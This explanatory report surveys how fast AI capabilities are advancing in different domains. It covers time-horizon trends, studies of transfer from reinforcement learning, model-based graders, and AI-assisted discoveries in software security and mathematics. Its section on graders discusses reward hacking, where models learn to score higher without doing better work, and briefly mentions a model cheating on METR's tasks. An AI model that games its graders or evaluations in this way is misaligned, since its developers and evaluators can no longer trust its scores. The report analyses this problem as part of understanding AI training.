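If one domain's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months and another's every 20 months, the gap between them widens almost sevenfold in a year and nearly 300-fold in three. If both double at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant, and the domain that is behind reaches each level a fixed time after the leader. A 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings, so at four months per doubling the lag is a little under two years. METR accordingly put computer use about two years behind the leading group. If that pattern holds, computer use should reach a time horizon of about 100 minutes in 2027.

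Recent scores show that computer use has kept improving, but not whether it is catching up. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, the successor to OSWorld, compared with 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75, but these are the agents' working times, and calculating a horizon requires human times. Astra's score is almost the same as the 72.36% that people achieved on the original OSWorld, but the two scores can't be compared because the tasks are different.

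If we use METR's assumed slope of 0.6 and treat all the tasks as equally long, the increase from Sol's 65.7% to Astra's 72.6% would be roughly half a doubling, so Astra's horizon would be about one and a half times Sol's. Two models from one company are too few to establish a growth rate.

AI has more clearly caught up on abstract puzzles. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. In 2025, METR listed the ARC-AGI series among the visual puzzles it might study next, and cautioned that some such puzzles were deliberately made harder for AI than for people. Astra's score is good evidence that a weakness can disappear once developers have a test for it, but weaker evidence about computer use, where tasks are more varied and programs differ between offices.

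### Driving and other physical work

Tesla's self-driving software had the slowest growth that METR reported, at about 0.6 doublings a year. METR used a separate method for it because driving doesn't divide into tasks with a beginning and an end. The natural measure is the average time between failures.

Driving also has to be much more reliable than programming, because a programmer can discard a failed attempt and run the agent again, whereas a car cannot redo a mistake made in traffic. Suppose the risk of failure is the same in every minute, and a car has a 50% chance of driving for two hours without one. The same car could drive with 99% reliability for less than two minutes. Raising that to two hours would take about six doublings, which is ten years at Tesla's rate and less than two years at the current rate for software. These numbers are illustrative and don't measure any actual car,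 but they show why slow growth is a much bigger problem in a domain that cannot tolerate mistakes.

Tesla's trend is weak evidence about physical work in general. It covers one company's software up to mid-2025, and leaves out robots that handle objects and other companies' driverless taxis. METR's comparison cannot show whether physical work improves slowly or Tesla's approach was slow.

### Whether progress has sped up

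Growth rates can also change over time, and they may not change in every domain. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. A flexible curve can always be made to match past data, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a given date, checked its predictions for the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

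A single straight line fit the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index poorly from 2023 onwards. Two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the current rate of improvement is uncertain. The cause is uncertain too, because developers were also expanding reinforcement learning and giving models more computing power for each answer in the same few months.

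These three results are less independent than they appear because all three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where AI companies have concentrated their reinforcement learning. New benchmarks that distinguish more sharply between models could also explain some of the ECI's acceleration. The time horizon avoids that problem because it is measured by how long tasks take humans, but the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found falls partly within the same period.

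WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. Epoch AI had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change. If the result holds, it counts against a simple division between fast and slow subjects, because WeirdML is itself a programming test. Unusually, it gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on such conditions. If so, the speed-up would depend on having tools and plenty of chances to correct mistakes as much as on the subject.

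### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

By the summer of 2026, METR's tasks were too easy for the best models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's update of 20 November, which covers abilities that matter for AI research and development. METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

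The length of the tasks AI can finish has continued to grow exponentially, doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Citing The Information, Faisal also reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This is well past the 16 hours at which METR's earlier measurements became unreliable. However, estimates of how long people would take are weaker evidence than timings, and if they are too high for the longest tasks, growth would look faster than it is.

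METR's evaluations of individual models show the same pattern. On 9 November, METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify. It based this mainly on information from Anthropic and a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

Results were weaker on the new tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers, who do similar work and were presumably good judges of it, rated the designs. Newsroom America reports that they considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. According to Faisal's article, however, no model clears the bar on judgement-heavy work.

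The first two statements are compatible if a design can pass METR's bar without being good enough for its staff to use, but Newsroom America does not define the bar. The safest conclusion is that models have improved at designing tests but have not yet produced one that METR wants. Nobody can calculate a doubling time for that improvement from two grades, "clearly below" and "borderline above".

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A person may need only a few minutes to decide that an argument is bad, so the task's length doesn't explain the difficulty. METR had already used a set of rated conceptual arguments in September, when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release. The standard of correctness in such a test is other people's ratings, so a model that disagrees with the raters might have poor judgement or might occasionally be right. This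 ambiguity is seldom a problem when a program checks code.

The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. Records from inside AI companies are also a reason for caution about the longest horizons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at 80% reliability, extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own research work. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

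## Whether training on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks

In METR's newest results, models do well on long tasks that a program can score and worse on tasks that call for judgement. The usual explanation is that reinforcement learning at scale needs automatic grading. If this is right, progress will stay concentrated in tasks that can be graded automatically unless training on them also improves performance on other tasks, which is called transfer.

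In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ties progress on a task to whether a model can practise it. The model must be able to restart the task, attempt it many times, and have each attempt scored automatically. Mathematics and code meet these conditions. Setting a shop's prices fails them because nobody can rerun the same month ten thousand times, even though sales figures score each decision. For tasks that a model cannot practise, Karpathy expects improvement to come only from imitation or from generalisation that developers can hope for but not plan.

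Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. This is a rule of thumb rather than a law, because nobody can test whether the relationship is proportional without an agreed scale of verifiability.

In remarks from April 2026 reproduced by Willison (2026), Karpathy also attributes the lead in programming to its greater value to business customers, which leads AI companies to put more of their staff on it. If business strategy lags because it is hard to grade, it will keep lagging however much companies spend on it. But if it lags because companies put fewer staff on it, it could start to catch up once a company decides it is worth the money.

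Toner's two questions, introduced earlier, are where else developers can grade answers automatically and how far the gains from training on checkable tasks spill over to other tasks. Toner argued in 2025 that at least one of these questions needed a favourable answer for AI to keep advancing rapidly. The deep explanation of the general factor also predicts spillover, while the contingent explanation does not require it.

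Some carryover is plausible. Toner points out that reasoning models seem to have learned to go back when they notice a mistake and to break problems into smaller pieces. Both habits are useful in many kinds of work. Researchers can measure how far such habits carry over by training small models on one subject and testing them on others.

### Training on mathematics and testing on other subjects

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared different ways of training a model on the same mathematics problems. The researchers used copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an openly available model with 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers. They trained another to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, keeping only those with correct answers.

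| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| PhD-level science (GPQA) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

Reinforcement learning and imitation both worked for mathematics. Although the training problems were all mathematics, reinforcement learning also raised the programming score by 11 points, and it did not harm instruction-following. Imitation lowered the programming score by 8 points and the instruction-following score by 27. However, it helped with science almost as much as reinforcement learning did, and with planning slightly more, so imitation can also transfer to other tasks.

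Huan and colleagues also measured how much each method changed the model's next-token predictions. Imitation changed them much more than reinforcement learning did, even on tasks unrelated to mathematics. This is probably because reinforcement learning strengthens some of the model's own attempts, so the model rarely has to produce text it would not have written anyway, while imitation makes it adopt another model's whole way of writing.

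In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Reinforcement learning on 5,000 mathematics problems raised its score on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs, from 58.5% to 82.9%. Training it to imitate 5,000 worked solutions instead raised its HumanEval score only to 62.2% and lowered its score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 71.6% to 65.8%.

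The starkest failure to transfer is in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026). Hassid, Adi and Schwartz trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes to imitate worked solutions in either mathematics or programming, using about 100 billion tokens in each case. The largest mathematics model got 92.5% on the same 500 mathematics problems and 0.0% on LiveCodeBench. The largest programming model got 60.3% on LiveCodeBench and 0.1% on the mathematics problems.

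A score of 0.1% is too low to be explained by a lack of transfer alone. Before this training, the same model scored 13.6% on the mathematics problems with a strict grader, and 56.5% with a lenient one that searched the whole response for the answer. So training on programming solutions either destroyed some mathematical ability or stopped the model from presenting its answers as the strict grader required. That grader required a mathematical answer in a box, and a model trained only to write programs may have replied with a program. Hassid and colleagues give lenient scores only for models without this training, so the size of the formatting effect is unknown. The drop in instruction-following that Huan and colleagues found makes it more likely that formatting explains much of the fall in the score.

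The experiment is good evidence that heavy imitation training on a single subject can make a model narrow, but it reveals little about current training methods. Hassid and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, and they note that developers usually train on a mix of subjects.

In their other experiment, they trained some models only on the worked solutions, with no pretraining. The largest still scored 51% on LiveCodeBench, only about nine points less than the pretrained version. A model can therefore get a respectable score in contest programming after reading almost nothing except solutions to programming problems. This means a high score in a subject that developers train on heavily need not come from any broad ability.

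### Learning a skill or bringing one out

Gains from reinforcement learning transfer well between mathematics and programming, but much less consistently between other pairs of domains. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems from one domain at a time. The logic problems were "knights and knaves" riddles, in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. The puzzles came from a collection of 36 types. The table shows the change in score in percentage points.

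| Training domain | Mathematics test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training a model on riddles about liars improved its mathematics almost as much as training it on mathematics did. But training on mathematics helped the model little with the riddles, 98% of which it could solve after training on them directly.

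Yang and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from pretraining. The pretraining data probably included a great deal of mathematics, so almost any practice in reasoning brought that knowledge out. It probably included far fewer riddles and puzzles of these kinds, so the model had to learn them from the later training. Yin and colleagues found that 1,000 training prompts were enough to produce most of the improvement in mathematics and programming. This fits the explanation, because 1,000 prompts is very little material for learning a subject.

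But training may do more than bring out knowledge the model already has. If it only made the model produce its best answers more often, the untrained model should catch up when given many attempts at each problem. Yin and colleagues allowed up to 32 attempts at contest problems, and the trained models still solved more of them.

If the suspicion is broadly right, gains should carry over best to subjects that people have written about at length, and worst to work that leaves little text behind, such as a lot of what Toner's colleague at Georgetown does.

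The evidence on science is less clear. Yang and colleagues' model started at about 10% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would score 25%, so it must often have failed to give an answer the grader could read. Training on mathematics raised its score to 20%, which is still worse than guessing, and the gain may come more from readable answers than from better science. Yin and colleagues tested the same base model and measured 43.4% both before and after training on mathematics. Huan and colleagues' larger model gained 15 points, which might be due to its size or to its different training problems.

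### Why small models may not settle the matter

All of the results above come from short training runs on one family of open models with at most 14 billion parameters. One of Yin and colleagues' runs took about three hours on a single machine with eight chips. According to Hassid and colleagues, developers now use thousands of training environments, each a set of tasks with its own way of scoring attempts. Training on so many different tasks might teach more general methods than training on one subject.

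How subjects are combined in training affects the results, even on a small scale. When Yang and colleagues trained their model on science and then on mathematics, it scored 25% on science, compared with 38% after training on science alone. When they trained it on mathematics, science and logic together, it scored 40% on science and 95% on logic, compared with 88% on logic after training on logic alone. A single-subject experiment could therefore understate how well a broad training programme works.

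Broad training programmes are also harder to interpret. OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, could be an example of reasoning skills spreading beyond mathematics and code, but OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning on browsing tasks made for the purpose. Toner could not tell whether the company had found a way to grade browsing on a large scale, or whether a little training was enough because the underlying model already reasoned well. Only the second would be transfer, but outsiders would see the same result in either case.

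This confusion is less of a problem with the secret-game puzzles mentioned earlier, Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026). The benchmark has 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game. A program generated random games, stopped them midway and kept the positions that had exactly one best move. The model reads each position as text and has to find that move. Epoch AI publishes neither the prompts nor example positions, so developers would find it hard to prepare for this benchmark in particular.

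Frontier models' improvement at these puzzles is decent evidence against the strictest form of the hypothesis, that models get better only at the tasks they are trained on. It doesn't show that they can improve without automatic grading, because developers may have trained them on similar games, and choosing the one best move is a checkable task.

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI built with METR, tests transfer between programming languages. An agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its code, using documentation, sample inputs and a copy of the program that it can run. The new version must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test, including those the agent never sees, which on average make up about a third of the tests.

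The tasks are large. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best rebuilt versions failed only one of 2,001 tests, on a rarely used command.

For its leaderboard, Epoch AI normally has agents write each program once in Go, a mainstream language, and once in Ada, which has far less public code to learn from. It reports that models do nearly as well in rarely used languages as in common ones. If models had mainly memorised patterns of code, the gap should be large. They seem to have learned how to plan and debug a program, which is mostly the same in any language.

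There are two reasons for caution. First, models have probably seen the original programs during pretraining, although they rebuilt some programs that they showed no sign of having memorised and failed to rebuild some that they did show signs of having memorised. Second, a test that compares outputs works in any programming language, so a developer could train on Ada almost as cheaply as on Go, and outsiders do not know which developers have done so.

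*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming* describes tests in programming languages that are deliberately awkward to write. One of them is Brainfuck, whose programs consist of just eight different symbols. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 often avoided writing it directly and instead wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code. Their scores fell sharply when the researchers forbade this. Finding the workaround is an impressive and fairly general skill, but it relies on Python, which the models know very well. A good score in an unfamiliar language may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model would cope if nothing familiar were available.

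Puzzles with one best move and programs with exact outputs are also very different from legal advice or management. Epoch AI considers it possible that reinforcement learning has passed a threshold beyond which models improve at everything together, but says it is less clear how much the gains transfer to tasks that are harder to check. METR's results on judgement tasks suggest that they transfer less to such tasks.

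### Graders for open-ended work

Developers depend less on skills carrying over from checkable tasks if they can grade more kinds of work, for instance by using another language model as a judge. The judge can be useful even if it could not do the task itself, since checking work is often easier than producing it. For example, Toner, a self-described terrible designer, can still tell a professional logo from an amateur one.

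A judge gives more consistent marks if it has written criteria. For a letter of legal advice, an expert might list the deadline the letter must mention, the weakness in the client's case it must admit and the claim it must not make. The judge decides whether the letter meets each criterion, and the total becomes the reward. The expert writes the list once, and the model can attempt the task thousands of times. The list works best for qualities the expert can name in advance, so it can undervalue an answer that is good in an unexpected way.

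A reward model learns its standards from examples instead. People, or sometimes another model, compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a training program fits a score r to each answer. A common formula is:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

This is the S-shaped curve from the ability scales described earlier, but it uses the gap between two answers' scores instead of the gap between ability and difficulty. Once fitted, the reward model can score new answers without human help.

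Developers can combine these methods. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) describes a system that checks answers against a key when a question has a definite answer, and runs tests on code. For web searches, where several answers may be acceptable, the system uses a reward model based on the formula above.

Yin and colleagues tested how much a reward model can add by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 open-ended chat prompts. The reward model scored Qwen's replies without being given correct answers. On AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares a model's replies with another model's, and the win rate is adjusted for length. The base model's win rate was 4.3%, compared with 29.9% after reinforcement learning on mathematics and 61.2% after training on chat with the reward model.

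More checkable training data did not close this gap. A model of the same size that other researchers had trained on 230,000 checkable questions from many subjects won 30.3%, almost the same as the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. In this experiment, training a model to do well in conversation required a separate kind of grader.

The reverse transfer, from chat training to mathematics and programming, was much stronger. The chat-trained model scored 79.2% on MATH500, against 79.8% for the model trained on mathematics, and was almost level with it in programming. It fell behind only on the hardest contest problems, where it scored 11.7% against 14.3%. This is some evidence against the claim that progress in mathematics depends on automatic checking. But the training may mostly have brought out what these small models had already learned in pretraining. If so, the result is less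 surprising and doesn't show that chat training could enable a frontier model to find new mathematical proofs.

The main weakness of all these graders is that a model can learn to score higher without doing better work. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, even when the grader gave that score by mistake. If a judge slightly favours long, confident answers, thousands of rounds of training can make the model give them habitually. Grading programs can have loopholes too, as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tasks showed. But a judge's errors are harder to spot, because there is often no correct answer to compare its verdict with.

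Yin and colleagues' results show why this is hard to rule out. Their models wrote longer AlpacaEval replies as the training prompts became more open-ended. Length and formatting do not explain the whole improvement, though. On another test, Arena-Hard, the chat-trained model won 77.0% of comparisons after the scores were adjusted for both, while the mathematics-trained model won 62.8%. But the judge on both tests was also a language model. If it favors some of the same qualities as the reward model, part of the gain comes from that overlap, and people might not find the replies more useful.

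A standard defence is to subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so that training maximises:

average reward − β × distance from the original model

A large β limits how much the model can exploit the grader, but also how much it can learn. Yin and colleagues set β to zero, so their models had no such limit. Whatever the value of β, the penalty cannot correct a grader with the wrong standards.

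The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports that, by April 2026, nothing concrete had come of a rumoured OpenAI "universal verifier" that would have extended reinforcement learning to every field. Without one, developers have to check separately in each subject whether a grader can be trusted. The most direct way is to have experts mark a sample of the answers the grader scored highest. That brings back some of the expense of human grading, and it gives no clear result in fields where experts disagree.

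## What AI has changed in the rate of discovery

A developer can train a model on problems that resemble a test, but not on the solution to a problem nobody has solved, so new discoveries are good evidence of a model's ability. They are weaker evidence that AI has sped up a field, because companies announce successes more readily than failures, and people were making discoveries long before AI. To measure a speed-up, researchers have to count all the discoveries in a field and compare the rate with earlier years.

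*How much has discovery accelerated?* (METR, August 2026) examines dated records of discoveries in software security, mathematics and optimisation. It looks for a change of slope around January 2026, when METR thought AI's effects might become visible. METR counted every discovery, whether or not anyone credited AI. The count therefore includes work by people who used a model without mentioning it, but a steeper slope could have another cause, such as more people working on the problem. METR describes its observations as very loose. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR expects some mistakes remain.

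### Software flaws

The clearest change was in reported vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use. OpenSSL is a widely used encryption library, and cURL is a tool for transferring data. The table's last two columns are calculated from METR's counts.

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | 2026 yearly rate compared with 2025 | Share credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
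| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

The rise extended beyond these four. By early August, the main US vulnerability database had as many entries for 2026 as for all of 2025.

AI probably caused much of the increase, but exactly how much can't be determined from the credits. Even excluding the flaws credited to AI, cURL's yearly rate was nearly five times that of 2025. Some people may have used AI without saying so, and others may have searched harder without it because they feared that attackers would use it. The dates are also imperfect, since Microsoft's entries are dated by when the company disclosed and fixed a flaw, not when someone found it.

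The counts would exaggerate the change if the extra flaws were all trivial. METR found that the more serious categories also grew, though generally more slowly. At cURL, the more serious flaws grew faster. Those rated above "low" went from 2 in 2025 to 14 in under six months of 2026, while low-rated ones went from 7 to 22. But most of the cURL flaws credited to AI were low-rated, so the total overstates AI's direct contribution to the serious ones.

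### Mathematics up to the summer

METR judged that progress in mathematics had probably sped up, but found the change hard to measure. New preprints in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but paper counts are a poor measure of discovery, especially when AI makes papers easier to write. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026), an analysis from June, found only weak signs that the number of papers was growing faster in most fields outside mathematics on the preprint server arXiv, although papers in its AI category had more than quadrupled in recent years.

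Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August, up from 4% in April. Only 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the rise may come from mathematicians acknowledging AI more often rather than using it more.

Lists of famous unsolved problems avoid the difficulty with paper counts, because people chose the problems before AI could solve them. METR checked several lists and found three problems that people had solved with AI's help in 2026. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a system of polynomial equations can be reversed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a counterexample with Claude Fable. METR considered three solutions weak evidence of a speed-up. Some of the lists were so short that decades could pass without a solution. For example, mathematicians had solved only one of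 the seven Millennium Prize problems since the Clay Mathematics Institute chose them in 2000.

### The autumn of 2026

AI helped solve two more Millennium problems within three months. In September, an internal OpenAI model resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company had begun training it only on 28 August. On 20 November, Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and limits how much the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long. It is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day using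 several checkers.

Between those two results, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. They include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that computers cannot efficiently improve on certain approximations to many optimisation problems, and of L = BPL, which means that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. Another paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Later that month, according to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), models from OpenAI and Anthropic each disproved the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about the minimum time computers need to solve certain logic problems.

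On 4 December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Its model constructed a space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere under continuous maps but not under smooth ones. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof shows one such space exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The accompanying papers also argue that there are infinitely many.

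One of the October results was a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which limited the error in estimating the number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8), or about 10^14 for x = 10^16. Six weeks later, Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis, which makes that limit about a million times smaller, or roughly 10^8, ignoring factors that grow slowly.

These results leave little doubt that mathematical discovery has sped up since METR's note. The techniques are also varied and go beyond brute computation. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reproduces the first reactions of the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who found a construction in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture completely new and bizarre. Other proofs reuse human ideas in unexpected places. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favourite tricks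 in the solutions to two very different problems. Similarly, Morrison (2026) writes in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that one of the result's two proofs follows a programme that Morrison had helped to develop, though the Lean version uses the other proof.

People contributed more directly to some of the results. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, which began in a simpler setting, and that Claude supplied a key idea near the end.

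### How often the models succeed

OpenAI's model failed on most of the problems it attempted. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) calculate in *On mass-produced math* that the 372 problems came from about 4,000 that OpenAI gave the model, a success rate of 9%. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

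AI succeeded less often in a test that Epoch AI had run shortly before, with the models available at the time. For *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 important unsolved problems from the hundreds that Paul Erdős left. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its solution in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five.

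The Erdős test understates what the models can work out, because writing a proof in Lean can take much more work than finding it. OpenAI's earlier disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in English and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The cost of the successful attempts alone can also be misleading. Astra's successful runs cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but nobody knew in advance which five problems it would solve, so the failed attempts have to be counted too. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

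### A record that rose without a new theory

Elliptic curves, which help to secure web browsing, are equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. A curve's rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all of its infinitely many solutions in fractions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and mathematicians have spent decades looking for curves with higher ranks. In 2006 Noam Elkies found one with a rank of at least 28. That record stood until 2024, when Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29.

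In August 2026, Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell announced curves of rank 30 and 31. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that Claude took days to beat a record that had taken people years. By mid-November, people had searched roughly ten billion billion curves and found three with a rank of at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation*.

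Every new curve came from the technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, slicing a particular surface in the right way, though the searchers found several other surfaces that work. Finding another curve with a slightly higher rank doesn't answer the main question, which is whether ranks can grow without limit. Lewis Combes, who helped to find one of the rank-32 curves, had half-expected some unpublished general method to produce a new record every week, but that didn't happen. As of November, AI had greatly sped up the search but had not advanced the theory.

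### Optimisation

METR's third group of records covers attempts to make a program or method do the same job faster or better. None of the group's seven series showed a clear change in slope.

The best-measured series is for Stockfish, a free chess program. Every new version plays 20,000 games against the same opponent on the same hardware. Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points (the standard unit of chess strength) a year since 2013, with no sign that the gains are accelerating. Its developers have credited a language model with only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster.

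In the nanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Five improvements credited to AI account for a fairly small share of the progress. The record has fallen regularly since September 2025, but METR can't tell whether competitors were using AI without saying so. In CIFAR-10, a similar contest for image recognition, an AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, an improvement that was not unusually large compared with earlier ones.

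The other four series are weaker evidence. The figures for Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems, end in 2025, so they cannot show a change in 2026. Records for compressing text and for the theoretical speed of matrix multiplication change so rarely that a few months without a new record mean little. The last series tracks solutions to a public library of planning problems, and the people who submit them don't consistently say whether they used AI.

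Even so, the Stockfish result complicates the previous section's idea that AI improves fastest where a program can check the outcome, because it is very easy to check whether one chess program beats another.

### Why the fields differ

METR offers four possible reasons for the unevenness.

The first is money. In April 2026 Anthropic promised up to $100 million worth of model use for finding and fixing software flaws, and other companies have similar programmes. If people spent as much on chess programs, Stockfish might improve faster too. But money is probably not the full explanation. METR quotes the AI researcher Jerry Tworek as saying that people had already used a great deal of computing on the nanoGPT contest with little success.

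Some kinds of discovery may be harder for models. An agent searching a million lines of code needs to find only one mistake, while an agent improving Stockfish has to beat a program that people have tuned for more than a decade. Developers may also have trained their models more on some of these tasks than on others.

Secrecy could also hide progress. AI companies publicise mathematical proofs, but they have good reason to keep cheaper training methods secret. OpenAI has said that GPT-5.6 Sol helped make its models generate text more than 15% more efficiently. Secrecy could explain some of the missing progress in AI training methods, but it can hardly explain the steady line for Stockfish, which anyone can download and improve.

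Finally, some fields may have better data than others, so a real speed-up may go unnoticed where the data is poor. This is a serious concern for the Erdős problems, because METR had to guess when people found many of the solutions. Poor data doesn't help explain the Stockfish result, since Stockfish has excellent data.

Difficulty and spending seem the most promising of the four, but they can't be separated using public records. To separate them, someone would have to give the same model the same budget in each field. The distinction matters for forecasts because money can shift quickly to a neglected field, while difficulty inherent in the task may last.

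A sharp rise in reported flaws may also be temporary. Old software contains flaws that nobody had time to look for, and new models may be working through that backlog. If so, reports will fall once the backlog is gone, even if the models keep improving.

### From a reported flaw to an attack

A discovery has a wider effect only when someone uses it. The security company VulnCheck counts both newly published flaws and flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. In the first half of 2026, published flaws rose 45% from the previous six months but known exploited flaws rose only 10%, so the ratio of exploited to published flaws fell by about a quarter.

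The smaller increase could be good news, if defenders are finding flaws and fixing them before anyone can use them. It could also mean that many of the extra flaws are of little use to attackers, or that attackers already had as many as they needed. The increase may not stay small, since attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its publication. VulnCheck says it is too early to tell.

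Aaronson knew of no direct practical implications of the October mathematics. One of the results is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation that underlies much of digital audio and imaging. It breaks a barrier that had stood since the 1960s, but the theoretical saving is well under a billionth for any data set a computer could hold, and Aaronson does not expect anyone to use it soon. He does expect practical uses to follow once mathematicians understand the new ideas. At the time, almost nobody understood the proofs, and a Lean proof establishes that a theorem is true without showing an engineer how to use it.

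### Protein structures and new drugs

In drug development, a major discovery can be far from its final use. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in a protein. Working out one shape in the laboratory could take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a narrow system that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, came close to the accuracy of laboratory methods for many proteins. By 2022 DeepMind and its partners had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times as many as laboratories had determined.

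A chemist can now start from an AI-predicted shape for almost any known protein, instead of waiting for a laboratory to determine it. This helps chemists choose which molecules to make and test. The predictions are less reliable for proteins that change shape or have no fixed shape, so laboratories still have to check the important details.

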